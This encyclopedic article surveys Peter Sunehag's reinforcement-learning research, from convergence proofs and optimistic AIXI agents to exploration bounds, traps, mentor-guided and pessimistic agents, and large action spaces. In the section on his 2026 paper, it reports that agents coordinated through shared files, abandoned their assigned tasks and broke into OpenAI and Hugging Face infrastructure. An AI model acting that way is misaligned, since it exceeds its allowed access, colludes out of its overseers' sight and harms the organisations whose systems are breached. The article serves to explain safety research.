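# Peter Sunehag's research, from optimistic AIXI agents to social norms among learning agents

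## Peter Sunehag's career and the basic ideas behind the work

Peter Sunehag is a mathematician and machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Sunehag's research is mostly in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn how to act from the rewards their actions bring. A large part of it is theory, developed with Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, about agents that start out knowing almost nothing about their world. Another part, done at DeepMind, consists mainly of experiments in which many agents learn side by side. Both bear on AI safety, because a capable agent will have to explore a world it does not fully understand and will probably share it with other agents. Sunehag wrote nearly all of this work with co-authors, so the views in a given paper belong to the whole group.

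### From functional analysis to DeepMind

Sunehag began in functional analysis, which treats functions as points in infinite-dimensional spaces. Sunehag's doctoral thesis at Uppsala University in Sweden, *Interpolation of Subcouples, New Results and Applications*, concerns pairs of such spaces and the spaces that lie between them. An operator that behaves well on both spaces in a pair also behaves well on the spaces in between, and Sunehag asked what happens to those in-between spaces when one pair sits inside another. Sunehag's 2004 paper on the same problem, *Subcouples of codimension one and interpolation of operators that almost agree*, is the earliest entry on the *Peter Sunehag* page of dblp, an online bibliography.

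Sunehag next worked on statistics while continuing in mathematics. Sunehag (2007), in *Emerge and spread models and word burstiness*, compared models of the familiar fact that a word is more likely to appear in a text once it has already appeared there. A year later, Astashkin and Sunehag (2008) worked on the problem from Sunehag's thesis in *Real method of interpolation on subcouples of codimension one*. By then, Sunehag's address was NICTA, an Australian research institute for information technology, in Canberra.

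The main theoretical result of those years is about optimisation. Sunehag, Trumpf and colleagues (2009), in *Variable Metric Stochastic Approximation Theory*, studied how to find the parameters w that minimise an average error C(w) when the data arrive a few examples at a time. Stochastic gradient descent uses each small batch to estimate the direction in which the error falls fastest, and takes a short step in that direction. A variable-metric method first multiplies the estimate by a matrix, typically to lengthen the step where the error surface is flat and shorten it where the surface curves sharply. The update is wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − aₜBₜYₜ, where Yₜ is the noisy gradient, aₜ the step size and Bₜ the matrix, which may change at every step. Earlier convergence results by Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun required the matrices to converge to a fixed one. Sunehag and colleagues proved that, even without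 this requirement, the parameters converge to the unique minimum with probability 1 if the eigenvalues of every Bₜ (its stretching factors) stay between two fixed positive numbers. The proof also requires that the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one, and places mild conditions on the noise and the shape of the surface. Under somewhat stronger conditions, with steps proportional to 1/t, the expected excess error shrinks like 1/t, and no method can improve on that rate because information arrives no faster. One application was an online version of BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients. For the guarantee to hold there, a multiple of the identity matrix must be added to keep the eigenvalues away from zero, which makes the algorithm behave more like plain gradient descent.

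Sunehag's joint work with Hutter began in 2010. Over the next five years they published 21 conference and journal papers listed on dblp, covering rationality axioms, optimistic agents and ways to reduce the size of large learning problems. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015) is their fullest statement of the theory. By the time it appeared, Sunehag was at Google DeepMind in London, according to a footnote.

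At DeepMind, Sunehag's research shifted first to agents that must choose among very many possible actions, then to groups of agents. His papers there include work on value decomposition for teams (2017), the Melting Pot test suite (2021) and a theory of appropriateness (2024). Joel Leibo, a DeepMind researcher who studies cooperation, co-wrote all but one of the works dblp lists for Sunehag from 2017 to 2025. The last of these is a January 2025 paper by Sunehag and Leibo on controlling large language models in simulations.

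Sunehag was still at Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2026. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a single-author paper dated 30 October, distinguishes how much information a task needs from how much computation it needs. For example, a short description of the rules and of best play determines which positions in a chess endgame are won, drawn or lost, but working out the full table takes an enormous amount of computation. Sunehag uses *grasp* to mean the performance a system can reach at each budget of computation when the information it receives is held fixed. A system with little grasp may still succeed by grinding through a large amount of computation.

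Sunehag appears to have given no interview or talk on AI risk, so the views have to be inferred from the papers. In the 2026 paper, which is unusually direct, Sunehag argues that developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities with their human users. Sunehag worries that a society of agents takes work to maintain, and that the agents may spend more and more of their effort on it. The paper's example comes from reports that OpenAI and investigators at METR and Redwood Research published in August 2026. Across hundreds of separate runs, agents had used shared files as message boards, and agents that read the notes abandoned their assigned tasks for collective projects. This led to a break-in at OpenAI's own research infrastructure and at the AI company Hugging Face. Sunehag uses this case to support the recommendation, but does not prove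 that an agent society would drift in this way, since the paper's theorems are about computation.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent picks an action, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent picks again. The reward is a number, and the designer wants an agent that collects as much reward as possible. The *history* is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including the many that will never occur. The *environment* is also a rule, one that takes a history and an action and returns an observation and a reward, or probabilities for them if chance plays a part. In Sunehag and Hutter's version, there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

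The *value* of a policy is the total reward to expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which roughly measures how many steps ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.9, that is 10 steps, and a reward 50 steps away keeps about half a per cent of its weight. With γ = 0.99999, it is 100,000 steps, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 99 per cent.

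Most reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the latest observation and the chosen action. A board game with the whole board in view comes close. Situations recur in such an environment, so an agent can try different actions on different visits.

A general environment carries no such promise. A door might open only for an agent that pressed a switch in another room a thousand steps earlier, with nothing in the present view to show whether it did. One can restore the Markov property by treating the whole history as the current situation, but then no situation ever occurs twice and there is nothing to learn from repetition. (Feature reinforcement learning, the topic of Sunehag's first paper with Hutter, looks for a summary of the history that is short enough to recur and still good enough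 to predict from.)

Many practical methods learn a *Q-function*. For a situation s and an action a, Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking a now and acting well afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = expected value of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that follows, s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that knows this function has no need to plan, because it can just take the action with the highest number. Suppose one action pays 1 at once and then nothing ever again, while another pays nothing now and 0.5 at every later step. With γ = 0.9 their Q-values are 1 and 4.5, so the patient action wins. With γ = 0.5 they are 1 and 0.5, and the quick payment wins. The switch comes at γ = 2/3, so the discount factor is part of what the agent wants as much as the rewards are.

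### AIXI

An agent can calculate values only if it knows its environment or has beliefs about it. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with beliefs about every environment a computer could simulate.

The agent considers every program that accepts its actions and returns observations and rewards, treating each as a possible environment. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. This initial weighting, called a *prior*, makes simple worlds likelier than complicated ones. After each observation, the agent removes the programs whose output didn't match it and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. If w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, the agent's beliefs are the mixture ξ = Σ w(ν)ν, and it follows the policy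 with the highest value in ξ, which is the weighted average of the policy's values in the remaining environments.

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derived AIXI from demands on an agent's observable behavior, starting with prediction. The agent must predict by naming a program, and its choices must be consistent with one another. Its first choice may depend only on the lengths of the programs and on what is at stake, and an observation that agrees with the chosen program must not change the choice. These four demands lead to Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that uses the same kind of weights as AIXI, and they lead to AIXI itself once the agent can act as well as predict. The proof that consistent choices imply probabilities uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result in the field in which Sunehag trained. Sunehag and Hutter also showed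 that the mixture over deterministic programs equals a mixture over a much larger class of random environments. An agent that uses it therefore loses nothing when the world is partly random, which answers the objection that a world made of programs leaves no room for chance.

Nobody can run AIXI, because calculating its weights would require knowing which programs ever produce their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for all programs. Hutter defined a bounded variant that limits both the length of the candidate policies and their computing time at each step. This variant is computable, but the number of possible futures still multiplies with every step the agent looks ahead. Joel Veness and colleagues built a working approximation in 2011, using a much smaller class of environments and randomly sampled futures instead of a complete search. Sunehag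 and Hutter point out that even this search ran only to the end of the current episode of a game. Simulating 100,000 steps for every sampled future at every move would have been infeasible. AIXI is useful as a subject for theorems, including theorems about safety. In *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter summarises a 2024 talk whose premise is that very intelligent agents would act to further their goals and so pose a potential hazard unless those goals fit with human ones.

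The prior is a more awkward problem, because faster computers would not help with it. A program's length, and therefore its weight, depends on the language it is written in. In their 2011 paper, Sunehag and Hutter give an example of how the choice of code changes an agent's beliefs even when the agent is equally ignorant in each case. A closed box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then splits the fruit, an agent with no other information gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. If the code has one letter per object, the agent gives each a probability of 1/3.

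A universal programming language, one in which an interpreter for any other language can be written, limits the effect of the choice of language. The weights it assigns are smaller than another language's by at most a fixed factor, which depends on the length of the interpreter. But an interpreter of only 100 bits already allows a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. This is tolerable for an agent that only predicts, since enough data will outweigh any fixed factor. An agent that acts is worse off, because its early beliefs determine what it tries and therefore what data it sees. Sunehag and Hutter wrote in 2015 that AIXI's policy is optimal by definition when judged by its own prior, but may be much worse in the environment it actually faces. That was one of their reasons for studying optimistic agents instead.

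### Several agents at once

When several agents learn in the same world, each is part of the others' environment, which changes as they learn. Their behavior depends a good deal on who gets the rewards.

For example, two agents might fish in the same pond. Each can hold back or overfish, and the table gives the first agent's reward, then the second's.

| | Second holds back | Second overfishes |
|---|---|---|
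| First holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent holds back, the first does better by overfishing (5 against 3). If the second overfishes, the first still does better by overfishing (1 against 0). The same is true for the second agent, so two agents that each look after their own reward end up with 1 apiece, although they would have got 3 apiece if both had held back. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

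Now suppose that both agents receive the sum of the two rewards, called a *team reward*. The four outcomes become 6, 5, 5 and 2. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, so the dilemma disappears, but a learning problem arises. An agent that receives a 5 cannot tell from the number alone whether it helped or got in the way, and with ten agents it is far harder to infer each agent's contribution from the team reward. Value decomposition is a method for addressing this problem.

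A team reward also requires a designer who controls every agent. Agents that belong to different people keep their separate rewards, so the dilemma remains. Outside a payoff table, restraint is usually a pattern of behaviour over hundreds of steps rather than a single move, and an agent has to discover it while the others are still changing their behaviour.

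## Optimism as a rational way to explore, and its dangers

An agent in an unknown environment has to choose between actions it knows to be fairly good and actions that might turn out better. If it maximises expected reward under one fixed set of beliefs, as AIXI does, it may stop exploring too early. It won't try an action that looks slightly bad on average, so it never finds out whether its estimate was wrong. Sunehag and Hutter address this by making the agent optimistic, so that it acts as if the most rewarding environment it still considers possible were the true one. The classical theory of rational choice doesn't allow this, so they worked out which of its axioms an optimist has to give up.

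### How bets reveal beliefs

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that receives offers of bets on an event with finitely many outcomes. A bet is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, giving what the agent gains or loses if that outcome occurs. The agent can find a bet acceptable, rejectable, or both if it is indifferent. In the 2015 version of the axioms, Sunehag and Hutter call an agent strictly rational if it meets four conditions:

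1. Completeness: every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. Symmetry: a bet is acceptable exactly when the reverse bet, with gains and losses exchanged, is rejectable.
3. Convexity: if two bets are acceptable, so is any sum of positive multiples of them.
4. Sure profit: the agent accepts, and may not reject, a bet that pays something whatever happens.

These conditions force the agent to have a single set of probabilities, and a diagram can show why when there are only two outcomes. Each bet is a point on a plane, with the payment if it rains on one axis and the payment if it stays dry on the other. By convexity, the acceptable bets form a wedge with its tip at the origin, which is the bet that pays nothing. By symmetry, the rejectable bets form the same wedge turned through 180 degrees. Together the wedges must fill the plane, and they can overlap only at their edges. If a bet lay strictly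 inside both, so would its reverse, and combining bets near these two would make every bet acceptable, including sure losses. Each wedge is therefore half the plane, and a straight line through the origin separates them.

The slope of that line is the agent's belief about rain. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 2 if it stays dry. Then it accepts bets whose average is positive when rain has probability 2/3, and rejects those whose average is negative. With more outcomes, the line becomes a hyperplane (a flat surface of one dimension less than the space), which gives one number per outcome. The sure-profit condition keeps these numbers from being negative, and they are unique once scaled to add up to 1. Bayes' rule also follows if we consider only bets that pay nothing on outcomes the agent has already ruled out. The agent only has to choose as if it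 used probabilities, whether or not it represents them internally.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already derived probabilities from betting odds. The 2011 paper makes that approach more formal and extends it to sequences of actions, taking the rewards as given and deriving the beliefs. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked on the opposite problem of when a reward can represent given preferences between possible histories. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they needed the standard axioms of expected utility plus one about how delay scales a preference.

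### Accepting both sides of a bet

The optimist keeps most of this structure. It either accepts or rejects every bet, never both. It rejects sure losses and any combination of bets that it rejects individually. But it keeps only half of the symmetry condition. If it rejects a bet, it must accept the reverse, but it may also accept both a bet and its reverse.

On the plane, the wedge of rejected bets can now be narrower than a half-plane. It has two edges with different slopes, so there are two probabilities of rain instead of one. In general the result is a set of probability distributions, and the agent accepts a bet if at least one of them gives it a positive average. (Reversing the roles of accepting and rejecting produces a pessimist, which accepts a bet only if no distribution in the set counts against it.)

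An obvious objection is that optimism can lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. If the agent considers two probabilities of rain, 1/3 and 2/3, it will accept a bet that wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, because the expected gain is about 0.27 when the probability of rain is 2/3. By the same reasoning, it will accept a bet that wins 0.9 if it stays dry and loses 1 if it rains. With both bets, the agent loses 0.1 whether or not it rains.

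Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent faces its decisions one at a time, so it isn't necessarily vulnerable to this trick. They favor optimism because an agent can see some outcomes only by taking the bet, and what it learns early can raise its earnings for a long time afterwards. They still recommend the strict axioms for an agent that can plan its whole life at once, since such a plan can include the benefit of learning. The weaker axioms are for agents that can plan only a short way ahead, which includes all practical agents in a complex world. The reply seems reasonable for an agent exploring on its own, but less so if another party can choose which bets it sees and offer both sides before the outcome is known.

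### A walk along a line

An example in the 2015 paper shows how the two kinds of agent behave differently. Six states lie in a row, and the agent starts at the left end. Each action moves it one state left or right. The reward is 0 at the starting state and −1 at each of the next four. At the last state, the reward is +1 in one version of the world and −1 in the other, and the agent can find out which version it is in only by going there.

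The paper gives no values, but we can calculate them for γ = 0.9 and equal belief in both versions. Walking through the four bad states loses the agent 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4. If the last state is good, the agent stays there and receives 1 at every step, which is worth about 6.6 when discounted to the start, so the whole trip is worth about +3.1. If the last state is bad, the best response is to walk straight back, and the agent receives −1 for nine steps in all, a discounted loss of about 6.1.

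The Bayesian averages these and gets about −1.5, which is worse than staying put, so it stays. It can't learn which version is true from the starting state, so its beliefs don't change and it stays forever, even if the good version is true. It would need to be about 66 per cent confident in the good version to go. The optimist considers only the good version, values the trip at +3.1 and goes. If it is wrong, it loses about 6.1, returns to the start and never makes the trip again.

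If the agents are patient enough, with γ above roughly 0.93, the Bayesian also makes the trip, because the permanent gain then outweighs the temporary loss. With γ below about 0.84, even the optimist stays at home, because the reward is too far away to make up for the loss from walking there.

### Guarantees for optimistic agents

In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter turned this behaviour into an algorithm. The agent starts with a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the true one. It picks the environment that allows the highest value and follows the best policy for it. After each observation, it removes every environment inconsistent with what it observed. If this removes the chosen environment, the agent picks again from those that remain, using the same rule.

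They proved that from some point on this agent acts optimally. Observations never contradict the true environment, so the agent never removes it, and in a finite class the removals must eventually stop. After that, the agent's chosen hypothesis correctly predicts everything it sees, so it gets the reward it expected. No remaining environment, including the true one, allowed a higher reward. The proof also relies on the fact that, with a constant discount factor, a plan that was best at the start stays best as long as its predictions come true. The agent can act optimally even if its hypothesis is false about, say, a room it never enters.

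The number of mistakes is also limited. If the current hypothesis will hold up for long enough that all later rewards together are worth less than ε, the agent is already within ε of the best possible value. Larger errors can therefore occur only in a short stretch before a contradiction, and a class of |M| environments allows at most |M| − 1 contradictions. In the 2015 paper the number of steps at which the agent falls short by more than ε is at most

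(|M| − 1) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

With 1,000 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 (where the highest possible value is 10), the bound is about 46,000 steps. It grows in proportion to the number of environments, which is a serious weakness because 30 unknown yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion environments. Sunehag and Hutter later reduced the bound for environments built from shared laws.

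Random environments rarely rule out an observation completely, so the agent drops an environment when the probability that environment assigned to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability any environment assigned. Bad luck can make the agent drop the true environment, with probability at most z(|M| − 1), where |M| is the number of environments. With 1,000 environments and z = 0.0001, this bound is about 10 per cent. If the true environment survives, the remaining environments come to agree about what happens under the agent's policy, and the policy's value gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. The result gives no limit on the number of errors.

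Optimistic AIXI applies the same decision rule to a finite set of mixtures, each of them a prior like AIXI's. For example, the mixtures could be the priors defined by several programming languages that seem natural. The agent discards nothing and follows the policy with the highest value under any of the mixtures. Sunehag and Hutter proved that it approaches optimal behaviour if two conditions hold. Every mixture must give the true environment at least a fixed share of its probability, and from some time on at least one mixture must not underestimate the agent's prospects. Using several mixtures eases the problem of choosing a language but, as they admit, does not remove it. Nobody can check the second condition without knowing the true environment. In *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (2014), they tried another approach to choosing a language, in which the agent learns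 one that makes its environment and good policies short to describe.

A finite class is a strong assumption. *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (2013), which the 2015 paper extends, lets the agent add environments from an infinite list whenever its current hypotheses have disagreed rarely enough. If the environment is deterministic and the agent maximizes only the next reward, the share of steps with errors goes to zero as long as it adds environments slowly enough. *A Dual Process Theory of Optimistic Cognition* (2014) presented the argument to cognitive scientists, explaining why optimism might be useful in human thinking as well as in artificial agents.

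### Exploring only to learn

An agent can also explore by looking for whatever it is most uncertain about. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, designed MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning) to do this. MERL works with N environments, which may involve chance. At each step it looks for the policy whose predicted value differs most between two remaining environments. If the difference is large, MERL follows that policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the reward it receives with the two predictions. It eliminates an environment once its accumulated errors are too large. Otherwise, MERL acts on the first environment left in its list, since all of them lead to nearly the same value. MERL tests environments on total reward because histories never repeat, so it cannot count frequencies.

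With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which MERL falls short by more than ε is of the order of

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N / (δε(1 − γ))).

For some classes, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. The result extends to infinite classes that a finite number of small regions can cover, with the number of regions replacing N. No finite bound exists for the class of all computable environments. The theorem is valuable for showing how the bound grows, since the constants in the proof include a factor of 65,536 and planning takes time exponential in the horizon.

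Two years later, Sunehag and Hutter called MERL's way of exploring irrational. Suppose one option has a return between 0 and 0.3 and another has a return between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores only to reduce uncertainty will try the first because its return is more uncertain, even though its best case is worse than the other's worst case. An optimistic agent has no reason to try it, but would choose a third option with a return between 0.2 and 0.85 over both, because that option might be the best.

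They then kept MERL's rule for removing environments but made its choice of actions optimistic. They showed that the bound stays the same up to logarithms for an agent that cares only about the next reward (γ = 0). They conjectured the same for agents that look further ahead, and expected the proof to be even harder than MERL's. Optimism is better justified here, although the theorem for MERL's pure exploration is stronger.

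### Traps

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best policy *from where it is now*. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) pointed out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that an agent that walks into a "hell" it can't leave counts as optimal, because no policy does any better from there.

Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about their own bounds, noting that an agent that can destroy itself can avoid all later errors by doing so. They also recall an example of Hutter's in which one of two actions leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest, and the agent cannot tell which is which. An agent that chooses wrongly makes only one error by this count, even though it gets no reward from then on. Lattimore and colleagues noticed that in some classes the algorithm with the fewest errors would head directly for a trap, and they blamed the criterion.

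Optimism can make this danger worse. Suppose an agent can safely earn 0.9 at every step or pull a lever. In one of the environments it considers possible, the lever brings a reward of 1 forever, and in 999 others it brings 0 forever. An optimistic agent pulls the lever, because one favourable environment is enough. A Bayesian agent that assigned equal probability to all 1,000 environments would leave it alone. The agent in the line example could walk home, but this one cannot undo its choice. The case for optimism therefore depends heavily on being able to recover from mistakes.

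Sunehag and Hutter suggest adding a pessimistic filter to the optimistic agent. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. That would save it from the lever. But the guarantees then apply only to the remaining actions, and the filter may have removed the best one. In the example with two unmarked actions, it removes both, and the agent has to consider them again. Sunehag and Hutter accept that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in every environment.

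Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a stronger result about more ambitious agents, which eventually act optimally in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. If no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore either destroyed or left unable to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it couldn't destroy itself.

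The proof shows that such an agent must repeat every computable course of action endlessly, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it has tried some course of action n times and then stopped. There is a computable environment that matches everything seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after try number n + 1. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop. If one course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent, and falls to zero in the long run. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.

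The theorem doesn't directly cover an optimist with a finite class of environments, because that class may not contain the environment with a reward for trying once more. Such an agent can stop exploring, though it may have fallen into a trap by then. An optimist whose class grows to include all computable environments comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't optimal in this sense and may decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk. That looked like a defect in the line example, but Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable in a dangerous world.

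### Mentors and pessimists

They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

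Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor. It also outperformed three agents that explored for themselves and kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. This was an easy test of safety because the mentor knew every trap. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

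Cohen and Hutter (2020) took direct inspiration from the 2015 optimistic agent and reversed its approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95 per cent. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models. If every action has a worst case of zero, pessimism gives the agent no way to choose between them, so it asks a mentor.

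Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is not too hard to compute, the agent's models include a copy of the true world in which the event ends all reward. Until the event occurs, this copy makes the same predictions as the true world, so no observation can count against it. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the top models, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody has to describe the catastrophe in advance. The agent also does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and asks the mentor less and less often.

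The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true world and that real rewards never fall to zero, and it does not protect against a catastrophe that the mentor causes. It may also require extreme pessimism. The probability that the agent itself causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the weight that the agent's prior gives to the altered copy of the world. If that weight is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time, so that the true world gains weight before the agent takes over. Even then, the full calculation is feasible only when the set of models is very simple.

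## Breaking large learning problems into smaller parts

The agents in the previous section consider whole environments and choose among complete policies, which is impractical in a complex world. In much of his other work, Sunehag looks for ways to divide a learning problem into parts that an agent can learn more or less separately. Each division relies on an assumption about how the parts fit together, and it stops working where that assumption is false.

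### Histories into states

Feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter proposed in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), sorts histories into a limited number of groups and treats each group as a single state. If the sorting is good, the states behave like those of a Markov decision process, and the agent can use standard methods such as Q-learning. The agent has to learn the sorting rule, or *map*, from experience.

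Hutter and Sunehag (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, studied a criterion for choosing a map. Each candidate turns the data into a sequence of states, and counting how often one state follows another gives a statistical model. The map's cost is

Cost = −log Pr(data | model) + penalty(n, S),

where n is the number of observations and S the number of states. With logarithms to base 2, the first term is the number of bits it takes to record the data with the help of the model's predictions. The penalty discourages needlessly complicated maps, but it must grow more slowly than n.

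Suppose a complicated map saves 0.01 bits per observation compared with a simple one, but its penalty is higher by 50 · log₂ n, where n is the number of observations. After 10,000 observations, it has saved 100 bits against an extra penalty of about 660, so the simple map scores better. After a million, it has saved 10,000 bits against an extra penalty of about 1,000, so the complicated map scores better and continues to do so as n grows.

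Hutter and Sunehag proved that, with a finite set of maps, this criterion eventually selects only maps whose models converge to the best one available. The proof relies mainly on two assumptions: a fixed number of recent steps is enough to determine the state, and the process can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. The theorem is mainly about prediction. For an agent that takes actions, it holds only if the frequency of each action in each state settles to a fixed value, and it leaves open how the agent should choose its actions.

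In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) turned the idea into a working program. Their maps are trees that use recent observations and actions, going further back in some situations than in others. Even with only two actions and two observations, there are about 210 billion such trees that go back three steps or fewer, so the program searches at random. It makes small changes to a tree and usually keeps those that lower the cost. The program first takes 5,000 random actions, then searches for a good tree and runs Q-learning on the tree's states.

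On four small problems, the program did about as well as Veness's approximation of AIXI, in minutes instead of hours. It also beat two older methods overall. In one problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can listen before opening a door, and it hears correctly 85 per cent of the time. It loses 1 point each time it listens, gains 10 for finding the gold and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. The program learned to listen twice, open a door if the two sounds agreed, and otherwise listen once more and go with the majority.

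Nguyen and colleagues call this policy optimal, but the odds they give don't support that. After a 2–1 split the favoured door is right 85 per cent of the time, so opening it loses 6.5 on average. It would be better to keep listening until one side leads by two. A counter with a few states could track the lead, but if the sounds keep alternating, no fixed number of recent steps is enough to work it out. The assumption of bounded memory can therefore fail even in a tiny problem.

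### Environments into laws

A good set of states alone doesn't reduce the number of environments an optimistic agent may have to rule out. The agent's error bound grows in proportion to that number, so Sunehag and Hutter also divided the environments into what they call *laws*.

An observation here consists of several features, such as whether a lamp is on and whether a door is open. A law takes the history and the next action and predicts some of the features. A set of laws defines an environment if it is *complete*, meaning its laws together predict every feature in every situation, and *coherent*, meaning they never contradict each other. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent discards the law and every environment that contains it. Without coherence, an environment might obey a law only some of the time, so a failed prediction would rule out the environment but not the law.

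The number of steps at which the agent falls short by more than ε is then at most

(|T| − l) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ),

where |T| is the number of laws and l is the smallest number that makes up a complete environment. Take ten features that are each either 0 or 1 and never change. They allow 1,024 environments, but 20 laws are enough, one for each value of each feature. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls from about 47,000 steps to about 460. For 30 such features it falls from about 49 billion to about 1,400.

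These are worst-case limits and are very loose in this example, since an agent that sees all ten features has nothing left to learn after one step. Laws help more when the agent learns different facts at different times. They don't help if the features depend on each other so closely that every combination needs its own law, because then there are as many laws as environments. The bound also doesn't limit computation, since the agent still has to find the most rewarding combination of the remaining laws.

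Sunehag and Hutter compare laws with learning classifier systems and artificial economies, in which many sub-agents cooperate on one task. Each sub-agent makes recommendations or predictions only in certain situations, and several may contribute to the same decision. The sub-agents usually predict future reward instead of observations. Researchers had developed these systems mostly by trial and error. A set of laws can be seen as a similar team of specialists, but also as the model of a single optimistic agent, so the error bound applies.

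### Actions into neighbourhoods and lists

Even with a good state representation, an agent may have too many actions to evaluate. A recommendation system can choose from millions of items, and calculating a Q-value for each at every step takes too long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) splits the choice into two steps, a rough proposal and a careful comparison.

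Their method represents each action as a list of numbers, and so as a point in space. One neural network, the actor, looks at the current state and proposes a point, which usually isn't a real action. A search then finds the k real actions nearest to it. A second network, the critic, estimates the Q-value of each of these, and the agent takes the best. In training, the critic learns from the action the agent took, while the actor learns to move its proposals in the direction in which the critic's estimates rise. The method assumes that actions close together in space have similar effects. The comparison at the end protects against exceptions, and some tasks need it more than others:

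| Task | Number of actions | Result with only the nearest action (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,000,000 | Good policy |
| Choosing 20-step plans on a grid with puddles | 1,048,576 | Near-optimal policy |
| Recommending items | 49, 835 and 13,138 | Poor; failed to learn with 13,138 |

Pushing a cart slightly harder changes the effect very little, and many plans for crossing the grid are equally good. Recommendations are less regular, and an item may be valuable in only a few states. The agent needed to compare more neighbours for recommendations, but comparing 5 or 10 per cent of the items gave results similar to comparing all of them. With 13,138 items, comparing all of them made training about 15 times slower than comparing 1 per cent.

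The paper gives a formula for how much extra neighbours help. Suppose half the actions near the proposed point are bad, with values 10 below the point's own, and the rest have values spread evenly between 1 below and 1 above it. A single neighbour then falls short of the best possible value by 6 on average. The best of 10 neighbours falls short by about 0.37 and the best of 20 by about 0.19, so most of the gain comes from the first 10.

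Exploration remained difficult. In the recommendation tasks, the simulator gave the agent a shortlist of likely items to explore. Without the shortlist, performance on the larger tasks was typically half as good. *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objected that the method may not suit actions with no natural arrangement in space. Researchers still use the method for comparison, for instance in *Breaking the Grid* (2026), which proposes another way of searching near a suggested action.

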